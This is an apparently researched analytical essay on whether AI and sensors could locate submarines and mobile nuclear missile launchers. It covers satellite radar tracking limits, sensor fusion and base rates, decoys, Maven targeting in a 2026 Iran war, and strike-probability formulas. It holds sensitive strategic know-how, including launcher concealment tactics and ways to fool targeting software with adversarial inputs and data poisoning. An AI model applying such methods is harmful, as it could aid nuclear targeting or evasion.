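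Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal responded to such claims in *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They caution that publications sympathetic to China regularly promote unverified claims of technical progress. According to Asia Times's summary, they argue that achieving the 5 per cent figure would require several connected layers of active and passive sensors, and presumably a great deal of data on what the target submarines sound like. They do not think the reports show that China has developed and tested all this to the necessary extent, but they take the reports seriously as a sign that China wants to close its nearby waters to foreign submarines.

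Their reply is persuasive. Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist affiliated with the US Naval War College, similarly told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful but that a fully networked system seemed optimistic. The study is reasonable evidence of what Chinese engineers would like to build for coastal defence, but very weak evidence that China could find American missile submarines in the Atlantic or the middle of the Pacific.

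### Open ocean, straits and bastions

David Stupples's forecast of nearly transparent oceans by the 2030s relies on AI as well as better sensors. Stupples expects the software to learn from past contacts and predict where submarines will go. In principle, this could help a great deal by shrinking A in the search formula. If software could rule out nine-tenths of a patrol area, the same drones could search the rest in a tenth of the time needed for the whole area. But a navy that has rarely detected American missile submarines on patrol has little data to train the software on.

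Stupples's comparison with radar is harder to defend, because it fails unless the ranges of underwater sensors grow enormously. A radar that can detect aircraft from 150 kilometres away covers about 70,000 square kilometres, so about 140 of them could watch 10 million square kilometres. Covering the same area underwater would take about 32,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres, or 3.2 million with a range of 1 kilometre.

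Others share Stupples's view that submarines are at risk. The Center for Maritime Strategy imagines AI-coordinated swarms following missile submarines, or forming a surveillance net across the ocean, in the "not-too-distant future", though it concedes that sending data through deep water in real time is a long way off. In 2020 Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that countering detection might prove impossible.

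Jones and David Victor disagree. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026), they argue that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they think physics sharply limits AI-driven networks of underwater devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Stefanick considers American missile submarines at sea essentially invulnerable, and likely to remain so for at least 20 years. He and Jones belong to the same Brookings centre, so their verdicts may not be fully independent. But Sanchez is also sceptical, and Horowitz, though much more worried about China's programmes, thinks AI-enabled transparency is unlikely because communicating underwater is difficult.

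The sceptics have the better case today about the open ocean. Their longer-term forecasts are less certain because AI may speed up the research itself.

A strait is much easier to watch than open ocean because the hunter has to cover a line instead of an area. A row of 13 sensors with a 10-kilometre radius could span the 250-kilometre Miyako Strait. It would take between 2 and 25 large seabed arrays, by the Chinese estimates for slow submarines. Japan and the United States could afford that. But a row of sensors detects a submarine only as it crosses, and then an aircraft or attack submarine has to take over. The submarine's owner can also jam the sensors, or keep the submarine at home if its missiles can reach their targets from there.

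Stefanick argues that in a bastion, the same technology protects missile submarines more than it threatens them. The defender's drones can recharge nearby and its seabed cables can run straight to shore, while a foreign drone has to make a long journey and then stay hidden. A foreign attack submarine also risks detection for as long as it searches. If the defender's sensors tend to find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four, and can improve those odds by adding sensors. Even if the intruder finds a missile submarine first and starts to follow it, the missile submarine can lead it through a field of sensors, a kind of protection CIA analysts called "delousing". The defender can also lay remotely controlled mines in shallow water.

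Atlantic Bastion partly fits Stefanick's argument, since one of its purposes is to help protect Britain's missile submarines. But the network is also meant to track Russian submarines that enter the North Atlantic, so it can threaten those boats while helping to protect Britain's.

Stefanick's argument is convincing for a long conventional war, in which a defender can sink intruders and has time to find them. It is weaker for an attack prepared in peacetime, when the defender can harass a foreign submarine but would risk war by sinking it. Stefanick himself thinks the most plausible way to threaten missile submarines is to trail them continuously, starting in peacetime when they leave port. This would require only a way to detect each departure and a vessel that could keep up for months, not a transparent ocean. Drones may be able to watch a port well before they can trail a submarine across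 an ocean, and until then attack submarines could do the trailing. The danger is greatest for states that keep very few boats at sea, such as Britain and France.

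## Can satellites find and follow mobile missile launchers?

A missile truck is in some ways easier to find than a submarine, because light, radar and radio all travel well through air. But its crew can hide it in a tunnel, and on the road it can mix with thousands of other heavy vehicles.

### From the garrison to the hiding place

In peacetime most launchers stay in fixed garrisons, which foreign intelligence can study for years. In a crisis, crews disperse them. CSIS calls China's garrisons highly vulnerable and expects the launchers to disperse to underground sites for protection, a move that would give American sensors several chances to detect them.

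Launchers rarely travel alone, and a convoy like the Soviet SS-25's is easier to recognise than a single truck. The crew also has to stay in touch with headquarters, by radio or by landline from a prepared site.

A launcher's size and weight limit where it can go. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) used photographs to estimate the dimensions of the launcher for China's DF-31, an intercontinental missile. With its missile, the launcher is about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and weighs about 56 tonnes, close to the upper limits for ordinary Chinese roads. The SS-25's launcher was roughly twice as heavy. Li suspects that China gave up some range and explosive power to keep the DF-31 small.

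Chinese state media described an exercise in which crews began moving only after a simulated nuclear attack, fitted the warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Li thinks crews would be moving too late, because the attack might already have destroyed the launchers. Li would prefer that China occasionally move a few launchers in peacetime, under cloud cover, and hide them at new sites. The warheads would stay in storage until needed, then follow in small vehicles.

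A missile train can only travel on railways, which are sparser than roads and easy to map. However, it can look like an ordinary freight train and travel hundreds of kilometres in a day.

### Why a location goes out of date

By the end of a missile's 30-minute flight, a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Luxembourg.

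If the launcher can't leave the roads, the attacker has to bombard only the roads in that area. Li estimates the number of warheads needed as

n = ρπR² / 2r

- ρ is the length of road per square kilometre, which averaged 0.17 kilometres in China.
- R is the distance the launcher can travel before the warheads arrive.
- r is the distance at which a warhead can destroy the launcher, about 2.9 kilometres for a 100-kiloton weapon.

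Li assumes that an American submarine fires from 4,000 kilometres away, which gives the launcher 14 minutes.

| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average roads | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The number of warheads needed rises with the square of both the launcher's speed and the attacking missile's flight time. For a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour and a 30-minute flight, the formula gives about 84 warheads on average roads.

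Li assumed that China would have twenty DF-31s. Even if destroying each one took 80 warheads, the United States would need 1,600, and its submarines then carried 1,632 of the type Li considered. Li therefore concluded that if the United States knew where every missile was when it launched an attack, driving away would not save them. China's force has grown a great deal since then, so bombarding it this way would be much harder now. Whatever the size of the force, the attacker needs a recent location for every launcher.

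### What different satellites can detect

Cameras produce the clearest images, and they have become far cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial satellites. The French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million each and could resolve objects about 10 metres across. The SkySats of the American company Planet weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and can resolve objects half a metre across. In 2024 Planet's 21 SkySats could photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company planned to raise this to 30 times a day.

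But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average coincide over land in only about 30 per cent of hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. All four were observable at once for 64 hours that year. An attacker who wanted to photograph every base just before a strike would have very few opportunities.

Some satellites also record wavelengths outside the visible range. According to Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), they can pick out trucks in a forest because metal and leaves reflect light differently. Heavy cloud still blocks the view, and Li notes that Chinese crews already use camouflage nets designed for several wavelengths.

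Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) avoids these problems, but it covers less area when it takes more detailed images. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) assessed four designs for Space Radar, a constellation that the United States then planned to launch from about 2015. A nine-satellite version could image about 600,000 square kilometres of North Korea and its surroundings per day at a resolution of 1 metre, but only about 5,500 square kilometres at 0.1 metres. The coarser images would cover the whole Korean peninsula more than twice, but a launcher would be only about 18 pixels long and two or three wide.

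Moving-target radar can scan large areas for vehicles because it filters out stationary objects. This is hard to do from orbit because the ground moves at about 24,000 kilometres an hour relative to the satellite, and software has to pick out a truck whose speed differs from that by a few tens of kilometres an hour. The radar also measures only motion towards or away from the satellite, so it can miss a truck driving across its line of sight, and it always misses one that has stopped.

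Satellites can also locate radio transmitters, and private companies already track ships this way. A missile crew can make itself much harder to locate by sending very short bursts or changing frequency, and this method cannot find a crew that transmits nothing.

| Sensor | What it detects | What defeats it | How often it can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Parked or moving vehicles, in detail | Darkness, cloud, roofs, netting | About six times a day (21 SkySats, 2024) |
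| SAR | Mainly parked vehicles | Trees, tunnels, nearby buildings and hills | After an average wait of about 4 minutes (21 Space Radar satellites, never built) |
| Moving-target radar | Vehicles moving towards or away from it | Stopping, driving across the beam, the same cover as for SAR | At best 64% of the time (the same 21 satellites) |
| Signals interception | Radio transmissions | Silence, landlines, short bursts | Only while the crew is transmitting |

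The figures for the 21 radar satellites apply to North Korea. They would differ at other latitudes.

The sensors partly make up for one another's weaknesses. If a truck disappears from moving-target radar because it has stopped, the same satellite can switch to SAR and image the spot. But at night or under cloud, tracking depends almost entirely on radar, and no combination of these sensors can follow a silent truck through a tunnel with several exits.

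### Why an image every few minutes may not be enough

Revisit time is the interval between one look at a place and the next. If a satellite constellation has a revisit time of five minutes, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 5 kilometres between looks, so the attacker has to search for it again within a circle of about 79 square kilometres. When the Congressional Budget Office simulated tracking with a model from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, it assumed between 0.5 and 2 other detectable vehicles per square kilometre. At that density, the circle would contain roughly 40 to 160 vehicles that the software might confuse with the launcher.

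If a truck kept moving for a day, the satellites would take 288 images. Even if the software picked the right truck 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting every image right would be about 6 per cent. The attacker could correct some mistakes later, and a real launcher would spend most of the day parked. But the attacker would need unbroken tracks on a whole force of launchers, and wouldn't necessarily know which tracks were wrong.

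The Congressional Budget Office concluded that following a single launcher might require a radar observation every 10 seconds. None of its satellite designs could sustain that rate. Even 21 satellites with the smaller of two radars could follow a truck for only about 1 to 4 minutes on average. Nine satellites with the larger radar averaged 5 to 6 minutes, and 16 to 19 minutes in the most favourable cases.

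These results may underestimate what software can do. The tracking model assumed that trucks move at random, but according to the study, better programs could use the way real vehicles move and the details of their radar echoes. Machine learning could help a lot, because it might learn which roads launchers tend to use and how their echoes vary with the viewing angle. It would still have to estimate where a truck went while no satellite had it in view. If a truck passes five junctions unseen, with three ways out of each, it could have taken any of 243 routes.

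The study also estimated that 35 to 50 satellites would be needed to reliably find a launcher in North Korea just after it had fired. An infrared satellite would detect the launch and direct the radar to the spot, and the radar would have three or four minutes to find the launcher before it drove away. A disarming strike is harder because the attacker has to find the launchers before they fire, with no flash to show where they are.

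Satellites also follow predictable orbits, so launcher crews can move during gaps in coverage. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*, an unsigned research proposal, argues that even short gaps are enough, because a launcher can move tens of kilometres in tens of minutes and then hide until the next gap. An attacker can rule out roads where satellites found nothing, but the area left to search grows again during each gap.

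Lieber and Press estimated that radar satellites could image the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least every 90 minutes. Gaps of up to 90 minutes are a serious problem, because a truck at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 90 kilometres in that time, and a circle of that radius covers about a fifth of the country's area. Their case therefore depends much more on the drones they expected to watch the roads continuously. Continuous drone surveillance is plausible over North Korea if the United States controls the air. It could not count on that control over Russia or China, so an attacker there would probably have to rely mainly on satellites.

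### Li's test of the American plan

Li asked whether Space Radar could follow DF-31s as they moved between hiding places in peacetime. The study assumed 21 satellites orbiting at 1,000 kilometres, each able to detect an ordinary missile truck from 2,800 kilometres away. The truck drove at 20 kilometres an hour, and each satellite kept it in range for about 13 minutes before another took over.

Roadside objects block much of a satellite's view. If a launcher drives 3 metres from a row of three-storey buildings, a satellite on the same side as the buildings must be at least about 51 degrees above the horizon to detect it. Moving-target radar also fails above about 70 degrees, when the satellite is nearly overhead and the echo from the ground drowns out the launcher's. That leaves only the angles between 51 and 70 degrees, and Li puts the chance of detection at less than one in four. The chance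 is slightly higher on a road between steep hills and almost zero on a road lined on both sides with broad trees.

Driving across the radar's line of sight hides the truck for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to travel 200 to 560 metres. This hardly matters on an empty road, but at a busy junction the radar might not be able to distinguish the truck from other vehicles when it reappears. In theory, a driver who kept adjusting course could stay undetected for the satellite's whole pass, though Li admits that this would require very accurate predictions of the satellite's position.

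China could also make the trucks harder to detect by covering them with a flat-sided metal box that reflects radar away from the satellite. Engineers measure the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, in square metres. For a given radar and scanning time,

ΩR⁴ / σ = constant

where σ is the truck's radar cross-section, R is the greatest range at which the radar can detect it, and Ω is the width of the cone that the radar scans (strictly, its solid angle). Because of the fourth power, a much weaker echo reduces the range only moderately. But the satellites are already 1,000 kilometres up, so a moderate loss of range greatly shrinks the area each one can watch.

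| Truck's radar cross-section | Detection range | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² (no special measures) | 2,800 km | 21 |
| 2 m² | 1,970 km | 50 |
| 0.2 m² | 1,310 km | 200 |
| 0.01 m² (theoretical limit) | 1,033 km | 2,139 |

Li concluded that Space Radar could not track China's mobile missiles continuously if China took simple countermeasures. Some of Li's examples of countermeasures are generous to China, since no long journey runs entirely beside tall buildings or under trees, and a truck shaped like a metal box might attract attention. However, China chooses the route and needs to break the track only once before hiding the missiles. Li also considered a constellation of 200 satellites too expensive, but that argument is weaker today because satellites and launches have become much cheaper.

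### The MIT model

*Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis by Thomas MacDonald, one of Lieber and Press's critics in 2018, modelled the whole problem, from detection to attack. MacDonald estimated how often different constellations of radar satellites would detect missile trucks, how the attacker's uncertainty about each truck's position would grow, and how many warheads would cover the possible locations. MacDonald then simulated attacks on a large nuclear power and a smaller one to find how many satellites would be needed to track the trucks well enough.

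The answer was 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a 21-satellite system would cost $66 billion to $94 billion over 20 years, in 2007 dollars. Keeping the research costs fixed and scaling up the rest gives about $140 billion to $200 billion for 50 satellites, which is roughly consistent.

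MacDonald also found that cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat such a system, and concluded that space-based radar was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles in any meaningful way. The Stanton proposal names jammers and simple decoys, and explains that they could be decisive because radar is the only satellite sensor that can search wide areas at night and under cloud. The argument about countermeasures should hold for longer than the argument about price, because jamming and hiding still work when satellites are cheap.

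### Cheaper satellites in larger numbers

The United States never built Space Radar, but private companies have since put many smaller radars into orbit. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 satellites. Each weighed 85 kilograms, cost $5 million to $10 million and could resolve objects as small as 0.25 metres. At least four other companies planned similar constellations. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small radars could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

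The low price per satellite exaggerates the saving, though, because by their estimate each small radar can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the Congressional Budget Office's satellites could. Matching the coverage of one large satellite, which they price at about $1 billion, would therefore take a hundred small ones costing $500 million to $1 billion, a saving of at most about half. The main advantage of the small satellites is that they can be spread out, which shortens the gaps between visits.

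Adding satellites also brings diminishing returns. For the smaller of its two radars at 1-metre resolution, the Congressional Budget Office found that the average share of time in which at least one of N satellites can image a given place is roughly

1 − e^(−0.0158N)

Satellite coverage is 28 per cent with 21 satellites, 75 per cent with 88 and about 91 per cent with 150. The last few gaps are the most expensive to close, and a launcher crew that knows the orbits can limit its movements to those gaps.

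Governments are building large constellations as well. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began launching one in May 2024, but how often the constellation can image a given place is secret. The office and the US Space Force have also been developing satellites that detect moving targets, to replace radar aircraft. Such satellites can work, at least against cars in the open, as Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour.

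China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years to 2024, which Fetter and Sankaran describe as a coordinated effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. One Chinese radar satellite, launched in August 2023, orbits high enough to keep a region in view for most of the day, but its resolution is about 20 metres, so a launcher would be smaller than one pixel. These satellites would be more useful against Russia or India, which have missile trucks, than against the United States, which has none. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that Americans would not have accepted nuclear missiles being driven around their cities.

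The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes radar, cameras and AI as already forming a single targeting system that can provide constant surveillance of the globe in almost real time. This may be a fair description of how quickly images reach a commander, but it is much less convincing as a claim that the system can continuously track a launcher. An image that arrives within seconds helps only if the launcher was visible when the satellite took it and a person or a program recognises it.

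### Recognising a launcher in a radar image

Human analysts couldn't search all these images. At 1-metre resolution, the 21-satellite version of Space Radar could have imaged about 130,000 sites a day, averaging more than 170 square kilometres each. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, doubted in the 2017 Inside Science article that the United States could combine so much information reliably and deliver it in time. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, so the volume of images is now a weaker objection, but reliability is still a problem.

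The best-known public test of vehicle recognition in radar images is MSTAR, a collection that American military researchers made in the 1990s. Its standard version has ten types of military vehicle. Neural networks can identify them with about 99 per cent accuracy when the radar's angle above the horizon is nearly the same as in training. Accuracy drops when the angle changes substantially, because a vehicle's radar image depends heavily on the direction of the beam. Some networks also learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, much as some sonar models learned to recognise individual ships.

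The differences would be much greater than these for a satellite looking for launchers, because it would view the launchers from many angles, under nets, beside buildings and among similar trucks. Parades supply good photographs of launchers but few radar images of hidden ones. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so an attacker couldn't be confident that its software would work in a war. A state could even disguise the launcher as a civilian vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one.

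Launchers are easiest to recognize at their garrison, where the attacker knows what is parked and can compare today's image with thousands of earlier ones. Fetter and Sankaran warn that this ability could be dangerous even if nobody can follow the launchers once they leave. A state that detected preparations to disperse might think it had only hours to strike. Occasional peacetime moves, like those Li recommends, would make such preparations harder to interpret and would mean that some launchers had already left.

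## Can AI turn weak signals into reliable targets when the other side hides and deceives?

A recognition program can fail by missing a launcher or by reporting one where there is only a lorry. When launchers are rare, false reports can outnumber correct ones many times over, even if the program is very accurate. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

### A million trucks and 100 launchers

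Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country contains a million truck-sized objects, 100 of which are missile launchers. A detector flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It finds 99 launchers but also flags 9,999 other objects, so only about one alert in a hundred correctly points to a launcher.

Suppose the attacker also requires an alert from a second sensor of the same quality, and the two sensors make their mistakes independently. This leaves 98 of the 99 launchers but only about 100 of the false alarms, so about half of the remaining alerts are real. A third independent sensor would leave 97 launchers and about one false alarm.

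This is a strong argument for combining sensors, but it depends on their mistakes being independent. Another photograph from the same camera adds little, because a lorry that looked like a launcher in the first will probably look like one in the second. A good decoy causes the same problem across different kinds of sensor. The last two rows of the table assume that the defender builds 1,000 decoys, each of which triggers every sensor as often as a real launcher does.

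| Sensors that must agree | Launchers flagged | Ordinary objects flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, no decoys | 99 | 9,999 | – | 1% |
| Two, no decoys | 98 | 100 | – | 50% |
| Two, 1,000 decoys | 98 | 100 | 980 | 8% |
| Three, 1,000 decoys | 97 | 1 | 970 | 9% |

The third sensor removes almost all the ordinary trucks but hardly any decoys. An attacker who wanted to hit everything on the list would have more than 1,000 targets instead of about 200.

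Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more launchers. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 100 launchers is about 37 per cent with one sensor and 13 per cent when two must agree. Acting on an alert from either sensor would raise that chance to 99 per cent but produce nearly 20,000 false alarms. Stefanick calls this trade-off between detection and false alarms unavoidable in sonar. Better software can reduce it but not remove it.

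Good intelligence can substitute for a sensor. If the attacker knows that all 100 launchers are among 10,000 objects near certain garrisons, a single detector produces 99 real finds and 99 false ones. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. A reduction that large would help the attacker as much as a new kind of satellite.

### How fusion works

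Suppose a radar satellite detects a heavy vehicle at a road junction at noon. Six minutes later, another satellite picks up a military radio burst from somewhere within 3 kilometres of a point 7 kilometres to the north. Fusion software has to determine whether both detections came from the same vehicle.

It first aligns the data by putting both detections on the same map and clock. If one clock is a minute out, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour will appear a kilometre from its true position.

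The next step is association, which means matching detections to tracks. The truck could have driven 6 kilometres in the six minutes, and the burst may have come from only 4 kilometres away, so the truck could have sent it, but so could any other vehicle in the area. A wrong match can attach a launcher's history to another vehicle, such as a timber lorry. Ten detections can be matched to ten tracks in more than 3.6 million ways, so the software usually discards the implausible combinations and keeps several likely ones until later data show which is most likely.

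The software then updates the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if launcher) / P(evidence if not)

Say the radar image alone gave a 5 per cent chance that the object was a launcher, or odds of 1 to 19. If a launcher would send such a burst half the time, and an ordinary truck would have one nearby only 5 per cent of the time, the burst is ten times as likely with a launcher. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. If a decoy transmits as often as a launcher, the burst is equally likely from either and should no longer count as evidence. Software that doesn't allow for such decoys will keep multiplying the odds by ten, giving an ever higher probability that the decoy is a real launcher.

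Finally, the satellite passes out of range and another sensor has to take over custody. The new sensor receives the truck's last position and speed, with an estimate of the error, and has to pick out the same truck. If it picks the wrong one, its later reports may be accurate but about the wrong vehicle.

A defender can interfere at any of these steps. For example, Stefanick writes that jamming and decoys can add uncertainty to searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking submarines.

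### Where machine learning helps, and the data it lacks

Machine learning can improve most of this process. It can recognise objects, learn how a type of vehicle normally moves, and detect changes between two images of the same place. It may also improve the search itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can.

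But the software must learn its probabilities from examples, and nobody has examples of a nuclear-armed state hiding its whole force in the days before a nuclear war. The same article notes that developers of AI for early warning would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there have been few real ones. Software for hunting launchers has a milder version of this problem, because there are plenty of peacetime images of garrisons, parades and exercises. But a simulation of wartime hiding can include only the tricks its designers thought of.

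The examples may also lack reliable labels. An analyst who suspects that a shape under a net is a launcher may never find out whether it is. A program that is right 99 per cent of the time on parade photographs and simulations could therefore do much worse in a war, and its owner would have no good way to measure how much worse.

### Ways of hiding and deceiving

Some countermeasures, such as nets, tunnels and radio silence, reduce the number of real detections. Radio silence helped protect Iraq's launchers in 1991, and tunnels saved many of Iran's in 2026. Nikita Lalwani, speaking to 80,000 Hours, gave the example of netting over roads, which would hide a launcher's route as well as its parking place. It would also hide passing lorries, so the attacker could no longer tell which vehicle came out at the other end.

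Other measures add false detections. To be convincing at several wavelengths, a decoy truck needs the right shape, the right radar echo and a heat source where the engine would be. It may also need a radio and an escort of support vehicles. At sea, Winter-Levy suggests playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. That might fool passive sonar, but active sonar could expose a small decoy by its small echo unless the decoy also imitated the echo of a large hull.

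Jamming drowns out the signal instead of imitating it, but the hunter usually notices and may be able to locate the jammer, though a defender can also jam empty areas. Destroying satellites would open longer gaps in coverage, but Lalwani considers it too provocative to be likely in peacetime.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways a defender can also attack the software itself. Adversarial inputs are data designed to make a neural network misidentify an object with high confidence. In 2019 there was no known complete defense against them, though training a network on such inputs helped somewhat. Data poisoning corrupts what the network learns. For example, a state might paint a distinctive pattern on its launchers for years of parades and exercises, then remove it in a crisis.

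Adversarial inputs are probably less dependable than poisoning against satellites. The defender doesn't know exactly which program the attacker uses, and a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another or not appear in a radar image. Poisoning is slower but needs less knowledge of the program, because the defender controls what foreign satellites can photograph.

Decoys look much cheaper than radar satellites that could track launchers, though public figures for the cost of decoys are scarce. If a convincing decoy truck cost $1 million, which is only a guess, 1,000 of them would cost $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of MacDonald's estimate for the satellites. Crews, fuel and shelters would add to the cost of decoys, but probably not enough to close the gap.

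### Does AI favour deception?

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argued that AI will help deception more than detection. There is good reason to expect this, because the defender can collect as many images and recordings of its own launchers as it wants, from every angle and in all weathers. It can train a recognition program on them, then adjust its decoys until the program can't tell them from real launchers. The attacker has to learn from whatever it happened to observe, some of which the defender may have staged.

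The main reply is that a decoy has to fool every important sensor, possibly for years. If the third sensor in the invented example wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the 1,000 decoys instead of 99 per cent, the remaining alerts would be 97 launchers, about 10 decoys and one ordinary truck, so about nine in ten would be real. The decoys could lose most of their value if the defender overlooked a single sensor, such as a ground device that measures a truck's weight from its vibrations.

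Decoys are also more likely to be exposed the longer they are watched. Real launchers need maintenance, guards and fuel, and analysts may notice launchers that never receive them. If each independent observation had a 2 per cent chance of exposing a decoy, only about 13 per cent of decoys would remain unexposed after 100 observations each.

This is a serious problem for decoys that stand in the open for years, but a defender can keep most of its decoys in storage and bring them out in a crisis, when they only have to work for a few days. The defender can also make the real launchers look more like the decoys, or like ordinary lorries. The attacker would know that many of the new objects were fake, but not which ones.

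Geist's side has the better argument when the attack is meant to disarm. The attacker has to identify almost every object correctly at once, whereas the defender only needs to leave the attacker doubtful enough not to strike, or to have a few missiles survive. The defender's advantage is much smaller in a long conventional campaign, because an attacker who bombs a decoy can look again and drop another bomb.

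### Maven and the speed of targeting

The 2026 war against Iran was a large practical test of AI in targeting. The United States used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) traces Maven to a 2017 Pentagon project for searching drone footage. By 2026 it combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. It could list targets by type, rank them by importance and suggest which unit and weapon to use. After a strike, it could process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Maven also incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude.

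American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI had shortened tasks from hours or days to seconds. Another senior officer said that intelligence on threats now reached aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

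That last figure describes warnings to pilots, but it also matters for hunting launchers. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only about 50 metres in three seconds. Faster processing could therefore remove one of the main reasons a launcher's location goes out of date. The weapon's flight time and the gaps between sightings would remain.

However, the number of targets struck is a poor measure of how many were the right ones. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks leaders confused speed and scale with success, and warns that operators have very little time to check each target. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, although American estimates in May indicated that Iran still had most of its launchers. An attacker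 can exhaust its target list while weapons survive, because the list includes only the targets it knows about.

### The Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN-backed investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. In May Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

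The school had once been part of a naval base. Satellite images cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Most accounts agree that the targeting records were out of date. Just Security reports that the preliminary inquiry traced the error to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Accounts differ on how much AI had to do with it.

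In March, officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources said the base had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the strike, since software that compares old and new images could have detected the wall.

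Later reports gave AI more of the blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the failure, along with old intelligence and images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes a more mundane failure, in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems were not connected and the note went unread.

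These accounts are mostly compatible. An old record was wrong, the correction was in another system, and a process built for speed led to a strike before anyone caught the mistake. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if someone fed old data into the AI platform, the failure was avoidable, because such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. It is not publicly known whether anyone had set up Maven to do this for the Minab target.

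The case is imperfect evidence about nuclear targeting, because the school was a fixed building that nobody was disguising. But it is a good example of how a single fault can defeat several checks. Reviewers who all rely on the same old record are no more independent than two sensors looking at the same decoy. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm quoted by O'Connor, says such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster.

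Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. That should help with fixed sites, where software can compare new images with old ones and with public records. Even Iranian business listings included the school, as Albergotti notes. But public records don't list a launcher hidden under a net, and a state that wanted to mislead an attacker could plant false records along with its decoys.

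## How likely is a complete disarming strike, and which arsenals are most exposed?

An attacker with a perfect target list would still have to destroy everything on it, and missiles sometimes miss or break down. Analysts estimate the result with a few short formulas. Press says the formulas he and Lieber use come from a 1973 article by Lynn Davis and Warner Schilling.

### Destroying one target

The chance that a working warhead destroys its target is

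P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

- LR, the lethal radius, is the greatest distance from which the explosion can destroy the target.
- CEP, the circular error probable, is the median miss distance, so half the warheads land closer than this.

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its typical miss distance, the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. Halving the miss distance doubles the ratio, which makes the exponent 4 and raises the chance to 94 per cent. Halving it again raises the chance to more than 99.99 per cent, leaving missile malfunction as almost the only cause of failure.

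To allow for breakdowns, analysts multiply P by the missile's reliability, R. If the attacker sends n warheads and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying the target is 1 − (1 − RP)ⁿ.

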